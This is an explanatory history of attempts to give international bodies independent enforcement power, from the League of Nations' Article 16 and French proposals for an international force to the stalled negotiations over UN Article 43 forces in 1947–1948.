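# Attempts to Give International Bodies Independent Enforcement Power, and Why They Failed

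## What it takes for an international body to enforce a rule

An international body is an organisation that states set up by treaty to do something they cannot easily do alone, such as inspecting nuclear plants or settling trade disputes. Most collect information, host negotiations and give advice. Enforcement means forcing a state to comply with a rule or penalising it for a breach. Since 1919, governments have several times planned bodies with independent enforcement power, the ability to decide on enforcement and carry it out without the consent of the target or of any single powerful state. These plans have dealt with military aggression, atomic energy and, in the 2020s, artificial intelligence, but with few exceptions governments kept the decisive powers for themselves.

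Most states keep most of their agreements, so enforcement matters mainly for the few violations that do occur. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), a study of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that outright violations are rare but can do deep damage to a treaty.

### Why international law has no police

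Inside a country, a person who loses a court case and refuses to pay can expect bailiffs and, eventually, the police. The international system has no supreme body with authority to punish breaches, as Dunworth (2019) points out in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*. The United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, starts from the "sovereign equality" of its members, so no member legally ranks above another. States therefore devise separate enforcement arrangements for each treaty.

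*Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) explains the difference with what it calls an enforcement chain. The chain starts with a rule of conduct, such as a ban on parking in front of a fire hydrant. A driver who breaks the ban must pay a fine. If the driver does not pay, a further rule requires officials to impound the car or an employer to withhold wages. At some point, a modern domestic chain reaches an official who is allowed to use physical force.

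Enforcing an international rule usually depends on other governments, which can shut the offender out of trade or other benefits of membership. Hathaway and Shapiro call this outcasting and count it as law enforcement. They acknowledge that it works only when the offender has benefits to lose, and that it favours powerful states over weak ones.

A wronged state may also act for itself, by taking what lawyers call a countermeasure. Dunworth gives the example of the United States, which moved to bar French flights because it believed France had broken an agreement on air services. A tribunal held in 1978 that the United States had acted within its rights. This remedy suits a country with a large aviation market to close, but a small country facing a large neighbour has much less to withhold.

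States would have to delegate extensive authority to an international police force, allowing it to decide or act on their behalf. Hathaway and Shapiro observe that a body that could use force against states would claim the same power over them that a national government claims over its citizens, and that critics attack the idea as a threat to sovereignty and democracy. A government that wanted such a force to restrain its rivals would also be subject to it.

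### The five steps of enforcement

Suppose a treaty bans factories that make a certain nerve agent. Varland, an invented country that has signed the treaty, hides one inside a pesticide plant. To close the factory against Varland's will, other states or an international body must complete five steps.

1. Detecting the breach. Somebody has to find the factory. A neighbour's satellite may photograph odd ventilation shafts, an engineer may defect, or inspectors may take soil samples. Satellites are weaker evidence here than they would be against a missile base, since much chemical equipment has both civilian and military uses.
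2. Judging it. Varland insists that the plant makes only pesticide. Somebody with recognised authority has to decide whether the evidence proves a breach, and whether the breach is a late declaration or a weapons programme. Revill and colleagues stress that such findings involve judgement and sometimes politics. An accuser that keeps its best intelligence secret invites the charge of bias.
3. Deciding on a response. The choices run from a request to put things right, through loss of treaty privileges and a trade embargo, to military force. Dunworth describes a ladder of measures that grow gradually harsher, and notes that it takes continued political support to keep climbing.
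4. Carrying it out. An embargo works only if customs officers in actual ports turn Varland's cargoes away. An air strike needs aircraft, crews and somewhere to fly from.
5. Paying for it. Inspectors draw salaries, and an embargo also hurts Varland's trading partners. The UN Charter foresees that sanctions may cause special economic problems for third countries, but it gives those countries only a right to consult the Security Council about a solution.

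If any step fails, Varland may keep its factory. The later steps also affect what Varland does before anyone detects a violation. The strategist Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains from cheating.

Let *G* be what Varland hopes to gain from the factory, *p* the probability that others discover it, and *C* the harm Varland expects to suffer after discovery. Roughly, Varland holds back only if *p* × *C* is greater than *G*. Better inspection raises *p*, but if other governments are unlikely to act, *C* stays small, and even certain discovery (*p* = 1) may not deter it. *C* can come from world opinion or the injured country's political response, both of which Ikle considered, as well as from bombs or embargoes.

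Not everyone thinks states calculate this way. Dunworth contrasts two views of why states comply with rules. On the first, they comply only when it directly serves them, so strong sanctions are essential. The second gives more weight to reputation, concern for the international system and officials' own commitment to the rules, so help and encouragement do more good than threats. Both views can be right about different states. A government that misses a deadline because it lacks trained chemists needs help getting them. Varland, however, built its factory on purpose, and the plans for strong international bodies were meant to deal with governments like Varland's.

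### Verifying, ruling and compelling

The word "enforcement" is often used for three different activities. The first is verification, which means gathering evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement. The second is ruling that a breach has occurred. The third is compelling the offender, which includes deciding on action, carrying it out and paying for it. A body can be strong in one of these and have no power in the others.

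The sensor network designed for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detects vibrations and traces of radioactive material from nuclear explosions. It can supply excellent evidence of a test but cannot penalise the state that carried it out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, has somewhat more authority. Its inspectors gather evidence, and its Board of Governors, a committee of member states, can find a state in breach, suspend its privileges and refer the case to the Security Council. Revill and colleagues conclude that such organisations have limited powers in hard cases.

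The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, rules on legal disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Charter requires a member that loses a case to comply with the ruling. If it does not, the winner can turn to the Security Council, which may act if it thinks action is necessary but is not required to.

A state can also compel another without an inspection or a ruling. For example, a state with a large navy can blockade a weaker one on its own suspicion. Whether or not the blockade is lawful, other governments then have only the accuser's word for the breach. Dunworth similarly argues that countermeasures are politically difficult without credible, independent confirmation.

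### How the Security Council decides

The UN Security Council has the widest legal power to compel states. In a January 2026 briefing on *Reaffirming international rule of law*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told its members that no other body can legally require all states to comply with decisions on peace and security. Only the Council can authorise the use of force, except in self-defence, which the Charter leaves to states.

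The members delegate this power to the Council. In Article 24 of the Charter, they give it primary responsibility for peace and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25, they agree to carry out its decisions. The purpose was collective security, in which all members promise to act together against any member that attacks another. *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter* (Levin, 2024) traces the design to the Second World War, after which the drafters wanted a permanent way to stop the next aggressor.

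The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Every UN member has one vote in the Assembly, which can recommend action but cannot order sanctions or force. A Council decision needs nine votes. Any nine are enough on procedural matters, but on everything else each permanent member can veto, or block, the decision by voting against it.

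The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains that a permanent member of the Security Council with doubts about a resolution may abstain and let it pass. This practice is looser than the Charter's wording, which requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members and could suggest that all five must vote in favour.

| Vote on a substantive resolution | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
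| Five permanent and four elected members in favour, six elected members against | Passes | Nine votes and no veto |
| Fourteen members in favour, one permanent member against | Fails | Veto |
| Ten elected members in favour, five permanent members abstaining | Passes | An abstention is not a veto |
| Eight members in favour, seven abstaining | Fails | One vote short |

Elected members therefore have some blocking power too, but it takes seven of them to do what one permanent member can do alone.

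A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI of the Charter, which deals with peaceful settlement, but not when it votes under Chapter VII, which deals with sanctions and force. If Varland were a permanent member, it could therefore veto every Chapter VII measure against itself. If it were a close ally of a permanent member, that member could veto the measures on its behalf. Revill and colleagues find that political division has in many cases kept the Council from reliably enforcing weapons treaties, particularly when the accused is a permanent member or a close ally of one.

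Other states cannot remove a permanent member's veto without its consent. Under Article 108 of the United Nations Charter, an amendment takes effect only after all five permanent members have ratified it. Other states also cannot expel a permanent member against its will, because expulsion requires a recommendation from the Security Council, which the member could veto.

Even a Security Council resolution that passes may not oblige anyone to do anything. Under Chapter VII, the Council first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It can then recommend measures, which states may ignore, or decide on measures, which states must carry out. Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study of the Council's practice, shows that the verb "decides" normally signals an obligation, while "urges" does not.

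A single resolution can contain both binding and nonbinding language. In 2007 the Security Council invoked Chapter VII in a resolution on Ivory Coast but only urged the parties there to cooperate with its sanctions experts. Negotiators sometimes leave the wording vague because they could not otherwise agree. For doubtful cases, Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2013) points to a test the International Court of Justice set out in 1971, which considers the terms of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter articles it invokes and the surrounding circumstances.

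Someone still has to carry out a binding decision. The Charter assigns that work to all member states or to those the Council selects. Article 43 also provides for states to make national forces available to the Council, but no state ever concluded the agreements needed to supply them. The Council can act against the will of a state like Varland, but it lacks independent enforcement power because it cannot act against the will of a permanent member and must rely on member states for the means to act.

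### Six questions and three kinds of failure

Readers can assess a body's actual enforcement power by asking six questions. The answers for the Security Council show how widely the steps of enforcement can be spread within a single system.

- Who detects a breach? Mostly national intelligence services and specialised inspectorates such as the IAEA's.
- Who judges it? Often an inspectorate's governing board, and then the Council itself, which is a political body and not a court.
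- Who decides on the response? The Council, by nine votes.
- Who holds the means? The member states, with their own customs services, banks and armed forces.
- Who pays? The General Assembly divides the UN's expenses among the members, and a member two full years behind with its contributions can lose its Assembly vote. The cost of lost trade falls on whichever countries did business with the target.
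- Can a powerful state block any step? Each permanent member can block the decision. A state whose ports, money or aircraft the plan depends on can also cripple the action, without casting a vote.

A plan for such a body can fail in several ways. Sometimes governments never agreed on the plan, and the body existed only in drafts. Sometimes they signed but never supplied the troops or passed the laws they had promised. In other cases they created a working body, with a headquarters and staff, and then denied it the money or access it needed. Varland, for example, could welcome the creation of an inspectorate and then refuse its inspectors visas.

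These outcomes show different things. A refusal to sign shows what governments will not promise. Governments that sign but do not deliver, or that later shut out inspectors they had accepted, have trouble keeping a promise once its burdens become clear. The body's original powers also matter. If an inspectorate with authority only to report describes Varland's factory accurately and nothing happens next, the inspectorate has done its job. The failure came at a later step, which governments had kept under their own control.

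## The League of Nations and sanctions left to its members, 1919–1939

The League of Nations was the first worldwide organisation that states set up to stop wars by joint action. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, came into force in January 1920 as part of the settlement after the First World War. The League had an Assembly in which every member had one vote, a smaller Council built around the great powers, and a secretariat in Geneva. Members promised to punish any member that went to war in breach of the Covenant, but they could still decide whether and how to do so. France wanted a stronger League from the start.

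### The force that France proposed

French officials finished their plan for the League in June 1918, while German troops were still deep inside France. The Spectator's *The League of Nations* (1928), an article on the drafting records, lists the plan's military headings, which included international forces, the strength of national contingents, a permanent staff and a commander-in-chief. Léon Bourgeois, a former prime minister, carried the plan to the Paris peace conference. A Reuters telegram of 11 February 1919, in Papers Past's *Proposed International Force*, reports that he proposed stationing the force in France, as the strategic centre of Europe. Other delegates could easily see that a force based there would protect France first.

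US President Woodrow Wilson chaired the commission that drafted the Covenant, and Lord Robert Cecil represented Britain. Bourgeois asked them for international control of troops and armaments, to help the League detect breaches, and for a permanent international force to respond to them.

President Wilson objected to giving the League a force, saying that critics at home already accused the League of putting American troops at the call of foreigners and that the US Constitution did not allow it. Cecil said that Britain could not accept the force either. Florence Wilson's *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace* summarises the minutes of a later debate, in which Cecil said that the League should not be able to command a state's soldiers without that state's consent. The French replied that a League without a force was only a philosophical treatise.

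The British did not object to force in principle. In 1918 a Foreign Office committee under Lord Phillimore had proposed that a state breaking its promise would automatically be at war with all the others, which would then use military, naval, financial and economic measures against it. But each government would still have commanded its own forces, whereas the French plan put them under an international commander.

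France then reduced its demand to a permanent organisation that would plan military and naval measures and make them "immediately operative in all cases of emergency", in effect a general staff without an army. Cecil offered a commission of military experts that would act only on the Council's initiative, and this became Article 9 of the Covenant. The French still objected at the full conference on 28 April 1919 but, according to the press report *Delegates Adopt Revised Covenant*, did not press their amendments.

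The French also failed to secure arms inspections. Florence Wilson records that they repeatedly urged the creation of a committee to check whether members were keeping their promises on armaments. The draft Covenant that President Wilson read out in February, which The American Presidency Project reproduces, instead had members promise a "full and frank interchange of information", with each government reporting on itself.

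### Article 16 and the resolutions of 1921

The League's enforcement powers rested mainly on Article 16, whose text and later amendments appear in the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*. The article applied to any member that went to war in breach of its promises to first take disputes to arbitration, a court or the Council. Such a war automatically counted as an act of war against every other member. The other members undertook to cut off all trade, finance and personal contact with the offender "immediately", and to stop non-members' citizens from dealing with it too.

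The provisions for military action were weaker. The Council had to recommend what forces each member should contribute, and at Britain's suggestion the drafters added that it would make these recommendations "to the several governments concerned". Members also promised to share the losses that sanctions caused and to let one another's troops pass through their territory. The Council could expel an offender.

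On paper, the Covenant's economic sanctions were stricter than those in the later UN Charter, because they were to begin without any vote. But the Covenant still allowed some wars. If the Council members outside a dispute could not agree unanimously on a report, the parties could fight after waiting three months. The French delegate, Léon Bourgeois, complained that the whole idea of obligation had disappeared and that states would need separate alliances.

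Article 16 also did not specify who would decide whether a breach had occurred. On 4 October 1921 the Assembly adopted nineteen resolutions, the fourth of which made it each member's duty "to decide for itself" whether a state had broken the Covenant (*Economic Sanctions*, a 1935 New Zealand newspaper reprint, Papers Past). A government that found a breach still had to apply sanctions, but one that did not want to apply them could decline to find a breach.

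Other resolutions slowed the response to a breach. A breach now entitled members to declare war but no longer created a state of war by itself. The Council would give its opinion, recommend a starting date and propose a joint plan. It could let some countries delay if that helped the plan or reduced their losses. Members would increase pressure gradually and cut off civilian food supplies only if other measures were clearly inadequate.

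The Assembly meant these rules to apply only until amendments to Article 16 took effect. Too few members ratified the amendments, so the rules remained in use.

The retreat happened partly because the United States had stayed out of the League. Under its 1921 peace treaty with Germany, no League action would bind the United States without its express consent. Members enforcing a blockade might therefore have had to stop American ships, or let American merchants take over the trade they had given up.

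By the end of 1921 governments had control of all five steps of enforcement:

- Detecting a breach. The League had no arms inspectors. An open invasion needed none, but secret rearmament did.
- Judging it. The Council gave an opinion, and each government made its own finding.
- Deciding on a response. The Council recommended a plan, which governments could accept in whole or in part.
- Carrying it out. Members used their own customs officers, banks and navies. The resolutions urged them to pass the necessary laws in advance.
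- Paying for it. Each country bore its own lost trade, with a general promise of help from the rest.

### The Geneva Protocol of 1924

The Geneva Protocol was an attempt to take back from individual governments the power to decide whether a breach had occurred. The Assembly adopted it in October 1924, with the support of the French government and Britain's first Labour government. Signatories would submit all their disputes to peaceful settlement. A state that went to war after refusing arbitration or rejecting the result would be presumed the aggressor unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise.

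Under the Protocol's rule, one dissenting Council member could keep the presumption of guilt in place, whereas a lone dissenter under the Covenant could prevent a finding. The Council would then call on the signatories to apply sanctions, but each was to help only as far as its geography and armaments allowed, and nobody would command a common force.

The Labour government fell within weeks. Its Conservative successor rejected the Protocol, and Foreign Secretary Austen Chamberlain told the Council so in March 1925. Britain had the largest navy in the League and would have had to enforce much of any blockade, at the risk of a clash with the United States. Canada, Australia and the other self-governing dominions did not want to be drawn into European quarrels, and British ministers disliked compulsory arbitration. Later that year, in the Locarno treaties, Britain agreed to guarantee Germany's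 borders with France and Belgium because they mattered to its own safety, but it would not make an open-ended commitment to every frontier.

### The Tardieu plan of 1932

France proposed another plan, named after its war minister, André Tardieu, when the League's disarmament conference met in Geneva in February 1932. Unlike the Protocol, it dealt directly with who would hold the weapons.

The French Delegation (1932) proposed to sort military aircraft by weight. States would hand their heaviest bombers to the League, which would decide where to station them and organise their command. States could keep medium bombers only if they accepted permanent League inspection and promised to make the aircraft available for joint action under Article 16. Light aircraft would stay under national control. Large civil aircraft, which an air force could convert into bombers, would belong to an international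 transport service, and the League could requisition them. A country that suffered illegal bombing could use all its aircraft at once, after notifying the League.

Similar conditions applied to heavy long-range artillery, the largest warships and large submarines. The plan also included a permanent police force of national contingents under League command, which could enter an area where war threatened. France offered a brigade, a light naval division and a group of aircraft. A second set of contingents would help a victim of aggression, with countries nearer the fighting contributing more.

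The French plan would have given the League the strongest air force in the world if states had accepted it. The French delegation described the choice as one between a League "possessing executive authority" and one paralysed by national sovereignty. The plan did not settle who would order the bombers into action. It called for a definition of aggression and guarantees of a quick decision, but left both for later proposals. If the Council's unanimity rule had applied, a single member could have blocked the use of the force.

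Other governments doubted French motives. France was the most heavily armed country on the continent, and the conference had met to reduce armaments, but The Spectator found no offer in the plan to do so. *France and the World Disarmament Conference*, a study that draws on French Foreign Ministry archives, supports a contemporary's charge that the plan's designers "did not mean to disarm at all". The terms fit that suspicion. The plan left the weight limits blank for experts to fill in, and no promise would take effect until every party had ratified the final treaty, so France could make a generous offer with little risk of having to honour it.

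In November 1932 France put forward another plan (League of Nations, 1932), conceding that a single plan for all countries could not immediately solve the conference's problems. Germany walked out of the conference in October 1933 and gave notice that it was leaving the League. The conference never agreed on an international force.

### Manchuria and the Saar

By then the League's response to Japan had shown that a clear finding might lead to little action. Japan's army began seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931. The League sent a commission of inquiry under the Earl of Lytton, and in February 1933 the Assembly found against Japan. Japan cast the only opposing vote, which did not count because it was a party to the dispute. Members agreed not to recognise the state Japan had set up, but they imposed no sanctions under Article 16. Japan announced its withdrawal from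 the League a month later.

The League had more success in the Saar, a coal-mining region on the Franco-German border. It had governed the territory since 1920, and the peace treaty required a vote after fifteen years on whether the Saar should join Germany, join France or stay under the League. As the vote approached, Nazi intimidation raised fears of violence and of French intervention.

In December 1934 the League Council sent an international force of about 3,300 soldiers to the Saar under a British general. Britain supplied roughly 1,500, Italy 1,300, and Sweden and the Netherlands about 250 each. The January 1935 vote on the territory's future passed without serious disorder, and about nine in ten voters chose Germany. The troops went home soon afterwards.

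So governments could assemble a working international force within weeks. But France and Germany had both agreed to this one, and the League already lawfully governed the territory. The soldiers were there to keep order during a vote, not to make any state do something it had refused to do.

### Sanctions on Italy, 1935–1936

In October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League. The Council found within four days that Italy had violated the Covenant. Under the 1921 rules, the other governments then stated their own views, and about fifty agreed. Austria, Hungary and Albania, all close to Italy, refused to join the sanctions.

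A committee of member states worked out the measures, which began on 18 November. Participating countries stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods. They also banned exports of certain materials to Italy, including rubber, tin and aluminium. The loss of export earnings drained Italy's reserves of gold and foreign currency. This was the first time League members had used Article 16 against a major power.

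The list left out oil, coal and steel. The committee had chosen materials whose supply League members largely controlled, and the United States, the world's largest oil producer, was not a member. Experts advising the committee reported in February 1936 that an oil embargo could become effective in about three and a half months if all participating members joined and the United States held its sales to their earlier level. Italian troops entered Ethiopia's capital in May. An embargo imposed with the other sanctions in November 1935 might therefore have affected the campaign, but one imposed in February would probably have come too late. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week, which sounds like an exaggeration given the experts' estimate.

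Britain could also have closed the Suez Canal, the main route for Italian troops and supplies, since it had forces in Egypt. An 1888 convention guaranteed passage even in wartime, but Britain could have argued that the Covenant overrode it. The larger obstacle was the likelihood of war with Italy. British naval commanders expected to win but feared losing ships that they might soon need against Germany or Japan. The French prime minister, Pierre Laval, wanted Italy as an ally against Germany.

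In December 1935 the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, and the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, secretly agreed on a peace plan that would have given Italy much of Ethiopia. The press published it, public anger in Britain forced Hoare to resign, and both governments dropped the plan. They still did not impose an oil embargo. League members lifted the sanctions on 15 July 1936, with Ethiopia under Italian occupation. Nearly all of them had condemned Italy's breach of the Covenant, but Italy's losses from the sanctions were smaller than what it expected to gain from the conquest.

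The League's last major use of Article 16 came after the Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939. Two weeks later, the Council expelled the Soviet Union. As the Office of the Historian notes, China, Greece and Yugoslavia abstained, and Iran and Peru were absent. The war in Finland continued for another three months.

### What the planners of the United Nations changed

American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials planned the League's successor in 1944. They concluded that one council should judge breaches for all members and be able to order sanctions, and that states should promise it armed forces in advance. The promise of forces became Article 43 of the UN Charter. The officials also concluded that the great powers had to belong, after the United States had stayed out of the League and Japan, Germany and Italy had left it.

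The planners of the United Nations gave the great powers a veto to keep them in the organization. Almost any member of the League's Council could block a substantive decision, and the planners reserved that power for the permanent members of the Security Council. But for votes on sanctions they dropped the League rule under which Japan's vote in its own case had not counted, so a permanent member could veto sanctions against itself.

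## The armed forces promised to the Security Council, 1944–1948

Many of the UN's founders saw the forces promised under Article 43 as its main advantage over the League. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, which completed the UN Charter, Luxembourg's foreign minister said the League had come into the world "without shield or sword" (del Valle, *The Expected Combat Role of the United Nations Military Forces*, 2021). But the promised troops would still be national contingents. Each government would recruit, train and pay its own, and the Council could call on them only if no permanent member objected.

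### From an international air force to national contingents

At the 1944 planning talks at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, the Soviet delegation under Andrei Gromyko proposed an international air force. Bombers could reach an aggressor within hours, while armies took weeks to assemble.

The Americans and the British preferred national forces. President Franklin Roosevelt had said publicly that June that he was not thinking of a superstate with its own police, and American officials doubted that the Senate would accept one. The Soviet delegation gave way in September, and in exchange the draft required members to keep national air contingents ready for joint use. This requirement became Article 45 of the Charter.

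Australia complained at San Francisco that Article 45 mentioned only aircraft. According to Levin, Britain replied that the wording merely stressed how quickly air power could act. The United States added that governments could agree to hold other forces ready too, and Australia withdrew its objection.

### Articles 43 to 47 step by step

Suppose that Canada wanted to promise the Council a brigade of 5,000 soldiers. The Charter set out the following sequence.

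1. The Council opens negotiations. Under Article 43 every UN member undertakes to provide armed forces, assistance and facilities when the Council calls, but only in accordance with a special agreement. Canada's agreement would state the number and type of its troops, how quickly they could move and roughly where they would be based. A country with no army to spare could offer rights of passage across its territory.
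2. Canada ratifies the agreement under its own constitution. Until then it owes the Council no particular soldiers.
3. The Council decides to use force. It had eleven members in the 1940s, and a decision needed seven votes and no veto.
4. Canada joins the discussion. Article 44, which Canada itself suggested, gives a contributor outside the Council a vote on how the Council uses its contingent. The United Nations yearbook quotes the Dutch delegate's name for this principle, "no military action without representation". Canada could not reopen the decision to use force, because that vote comes first.
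5. The Military Staff Committee plans the operation. Under Articles 46 and 47 this committee consists of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, and it directs the forces' overall strategy under the Council's authority. The Philippines wanted every UN member's chief of staff on it, but the San Francisco conference thought that so large a body could not make military decisions. The Charter left the question of who would command in the field for later.

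A ratified agreement would have obliged Canada to send its brigade, whereas the League's Council could only have recommended that it do so. But without an agreement Canada had no such obligation, and the Charter set no deadline for concluding agreements beyond "as soon as possible".

In December 1945, before negotiations began, the US Congress passed the United Nations Participation Act, which allowed the president to negotiate an agreement with the Council but required Congress to approve it by an act or joint resolution. The president could then send the promised forces whenever the Council called for them, without asking Congress again, but could not use the act to send more than the agreement listed. Congress risked little by giving up its say over each use, since the president's representative could veto any Council resolution calling for American troops.

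### The report of April 1947

The Security Council asked the Military Staff Committee in February 1946 to study Article 43. A year later the committee had produced no recommendations, and the Council gave it until 30 April 1947 to propose basic principles. The committee met the deadline with a report of 41 articles. The five delegations agreed on 25 of them and disagreed on 16, including two that the Soviet Union would accept only if the other delegations accepted its position on a third.

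The United Nations' *Article 43*, the organisation's own account of the negotiations, reproduces all 41 articles. Those that were agreed show how much control every permanent member meant to keep. The forces would consist of existing national units, which would stay under the exclusive command of their own governments until the Council called for them. Even then, each contingent would keep its national commander and its national discipline. The commander could communicate directly with the authorities at home "on all matters". A commander who objected to an order could therefore consult his government, and the articles did not specify what would happen if the government objected too.

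The five permanent members also agreed that they would supply most of the forces at first, and that nobody would press a country to enlarge its army to contribute.

### The disputes in the Council

The Council debated the report in June and July 1947. The talks stopped because the permanent members disagreed over Article 11, which covered what each of them should contribute. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted "comparable" contributions, which could differ widely in their mix of land, sea and air forces. The Soviet Union wanted equal contributions, with the same strength and mix from each member.

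In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Meeting* (1947), the American delegate, Herschel Johnson, drew on the experience of the Second World War to call for a mobile force that could strike quickly at long range. He said the countries that already had such forces should supply most of them, and the others could make up the difference with other troops or with facilities. Few countries besides the United States had long-range bombers and carrier fleets in 1947, so under his plan the United States would have supplied most of the Council's most powerful weapons.

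Gromyko objected to unequal contributions from the five permanent members. He told the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Thirty-Ninth Meeting* (1947) that all five bore equal responsibility for peace, and that unequal shares would let some of them dominate the force and use it for their own ends. He also thought a small force would be enough, since Germany and Japan were beaten and the General Assembly had just called for general disarmament. The weaker powers could then match the stronger ones without much trouble, and any power unable to do so could ask the Council for an exception.

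Other members answered him at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1947). Brazil's delegate said equality would reduce all five permanent members' air and naval contributions to the level of the weakest. China's delegate thought it absurd to match "a gun for a gun". Syria's delegate recalled that in the UN's budget debate the United States had argued that equal sovereignty meant equal contributions, and that the Soviet Union and everyone else had opposed the idea.

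Gromyko's offer of exceptions partly met Brazil's objection, but the Council would have had to approve each exception, and any permanent member could have vetoed it. The Soviet Union could thus have limited the American share of the force case by case, which the Western text would not have allowed it to do.

The second dispute was over bases. Johnson said that the huge forces his country had raised for the war could not reach the enemy without bases nearby, and that the Council would need a system of them around the world. Gromyko replied that Article 43 mentioned "facilities" but not bases. He expected powerful states to use bases to pressure the countries that provided them. For similar reasons, he rejected a general guarantee of passage and insisted that each state should settle its own terms. China's delegate treated the matter as a disagreement over the meaning of a word, but American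 and British forces already had bases across much of the world, and a UN agreement would have given some of them a new legal standing.

The two sides also disagreed about where the contingents should be stationed between operations. The Soviet Union wanted them inside their own countries, except for those occupying former enemy states. The United States, Britain and China would have let each government station its contingent wherever the troops had a legal right to be. Johnson considered it an advantage that contingents were already spread around the world, because some would be close to any crisis. Gromyko said that idle troops should not be on foreign soil. France offered a list of permitted places, including strategic areas that the Council might specify, but Gromyko saw little difference between that and the American position.

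Withdrawal seemed a smaller matter on paper, but the choice of voting rule would determine what a permanent member could do with its veto. The Western text told troops to leave "as soon as possible" after an operation, on dates set by the Council. The Soviet text told them to leave within 30 to 90 days unless the Council decided otherwise. Gromyko pointed out that the Western text required a Council vote to bring the troops home, so one permanent member could keep them abroad by vetoing it. Under his own text, one permanent member could send them home by vetoing an extension, even if fighting was likely to resume.

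The permanent members also disagreed on lesser points. The Soviet Union and France wanted each contributor to equip and supply its own troops unless the Council made an exception. Gromyko suspected that countries which supplied other countries' armies would come to influence those countries' governments. China and France wanted members to be able to withdraw their forces in a "national emergency". Gromyko called this a way of escaping the obligation, and Britain and the United States did not accept the clause either.

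### How large a force

On 25 June the Council asked the Military Staff Committee for provisional estimates of the total force, not each country's share. The American, British and French delegations answered on 30 June. According to The Harvard Crimson's news round-up *House Passes Legislation Enabling Hawaii to*, the Soviet delegation gave no figures at first because it wanted the Council to settle the principles before discussing numbers. The UN Military Staff Committee's *Lettre en date du 2 juillet 1948 adressée au Président du Conseil* (1948) records that all five delegations had submitted estimates by the end of July. Papers Past's *Estimates of Police Force for U.N.O*, a press report of 30 June, gives the American totals and part of the British estimate.

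| Delegation | Army divisions | Aircraft | Battleships | Aircraft carriers | Cruisers | Destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 3,800 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 84 |
| France | 16 | 1,275 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18–24 |
| United Kingdom, broadly supported by China | 8–12 | 1,200 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Soviet Union | 12 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 5–6 | 24 |

An American division had about 14,000 soldiers at full strength, so twenty divisions would have had about 280,000, not counting supply and support units. The US Army then kept only about half that many divisions active, so the Americans were evidently counting on other countries for much of the infantry while they supplied aircraft and ships.

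On land the Soviet estimate was no smaller than the British one. The American and Soviet estimates differed most in the means of fighting far from home. The United States wanted three times as many aircraft as the Soviet Union, and six carriers where the Soviet Union wanted none. A force without carriers depends on airfields within range of the fighting. Under the Soviet proposals it would also have had no guaranteed bases and would have started from its members' own territory. Such a force might have dealt with an aggressor next door to a major contributor, but it would have had great trouble landing an army on a distant coast, the task that best suited the American force.

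None of these forces could have defeated a great power; the Soviet Union alone had nearly three million people in uniform in 1948. The estimates make sense only for wars against small and medium-sized states, and the veto already limited the Council to those.

### The end of the talks and the UN Guard

The Council provisionally adopted the articles on which the five agreed and then turned to the others. It could not agree on Article 11, adjourned on 15 July 1947 and never took up the remaining disputes. The General Assembly had hoped to speed up the work, and Johnson had wanted a result in time for its September session.

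The officers continued working for another year. A subcommittee tried to reconcile the estimates and reported in December 1947, and the full Military Staff Committee spent the first half of 1948 on its findings. On 2 July 1948 the committee told the Council that it could not carry out the final review of the force's strength and composition. That review depended on principles the Council had still not settled. By then the same governments were also deadlocked over the control of atomic energy.

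In a speech at Harvard in June 1948, Trygve Lie, the first UN Secretary-General, suggested a much smaller force, a UN Guard of 1,000 to 5,000 people whom the Secretary-General would recruit directly. They would protect UN missions and help supervise truces and votes, but would not fight aggressors. After members of Lehi, a Zionist armed group, murdered the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem that September, Lie put a reduced plan to the General Assembly for 300 guards on permanent duty and 500 in reserve.

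The Guard would have been the first armed body whose members worked for the UN rather than a government. The Soviet Union argued that it was illegal because the Charter provided for armed forces only through Article 43. The United States and Britain gave Lie little help and worried about the cost. In 1949 he settled for a Field Service of up to 300 people, who would drive vehicles, run radios and provide security for UN missions, along with a list of people the UN could call on as observers. The Assembly approved both. Fear of Soviet influence alone does not easily explain Western coolness towards the Guard, since the Secretary-General would have controlled it and Lie was on reasonably good terms with Washington.

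### The Cold War or the design

Historians have offered two main explanations for the failure of the Article 43 forces. Levin cites Eric Grove for the view that the failure grew out of early Cold War politics, and Jonathan Soffer for the view that governments did not want to surrender control of their armies. A related argument is that the forces could never have done their main job, because the states most able to start a large war had a veto.

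There is good evidence for the Cold War explanation. The Soviet Union stood alone on eleven of the sixteen disputed articles. The timing of the debate was also bad. President Harry Truman had promised in March 1947 to support countries resisting communist pressure, and the American plan to rebuild Europe became public on 5 June, the day before Gromyko's long speech. His complaints about bases and overstaying troops concerned American and British forces already abroad. The other five disputed articles fit the explanation less well. France had its own text on two of them. On the other three, countries took sides across the Cold War divide, with France joining the Soviet Union on supply and the United States joining the Soviet Union on the appointment of commanders.

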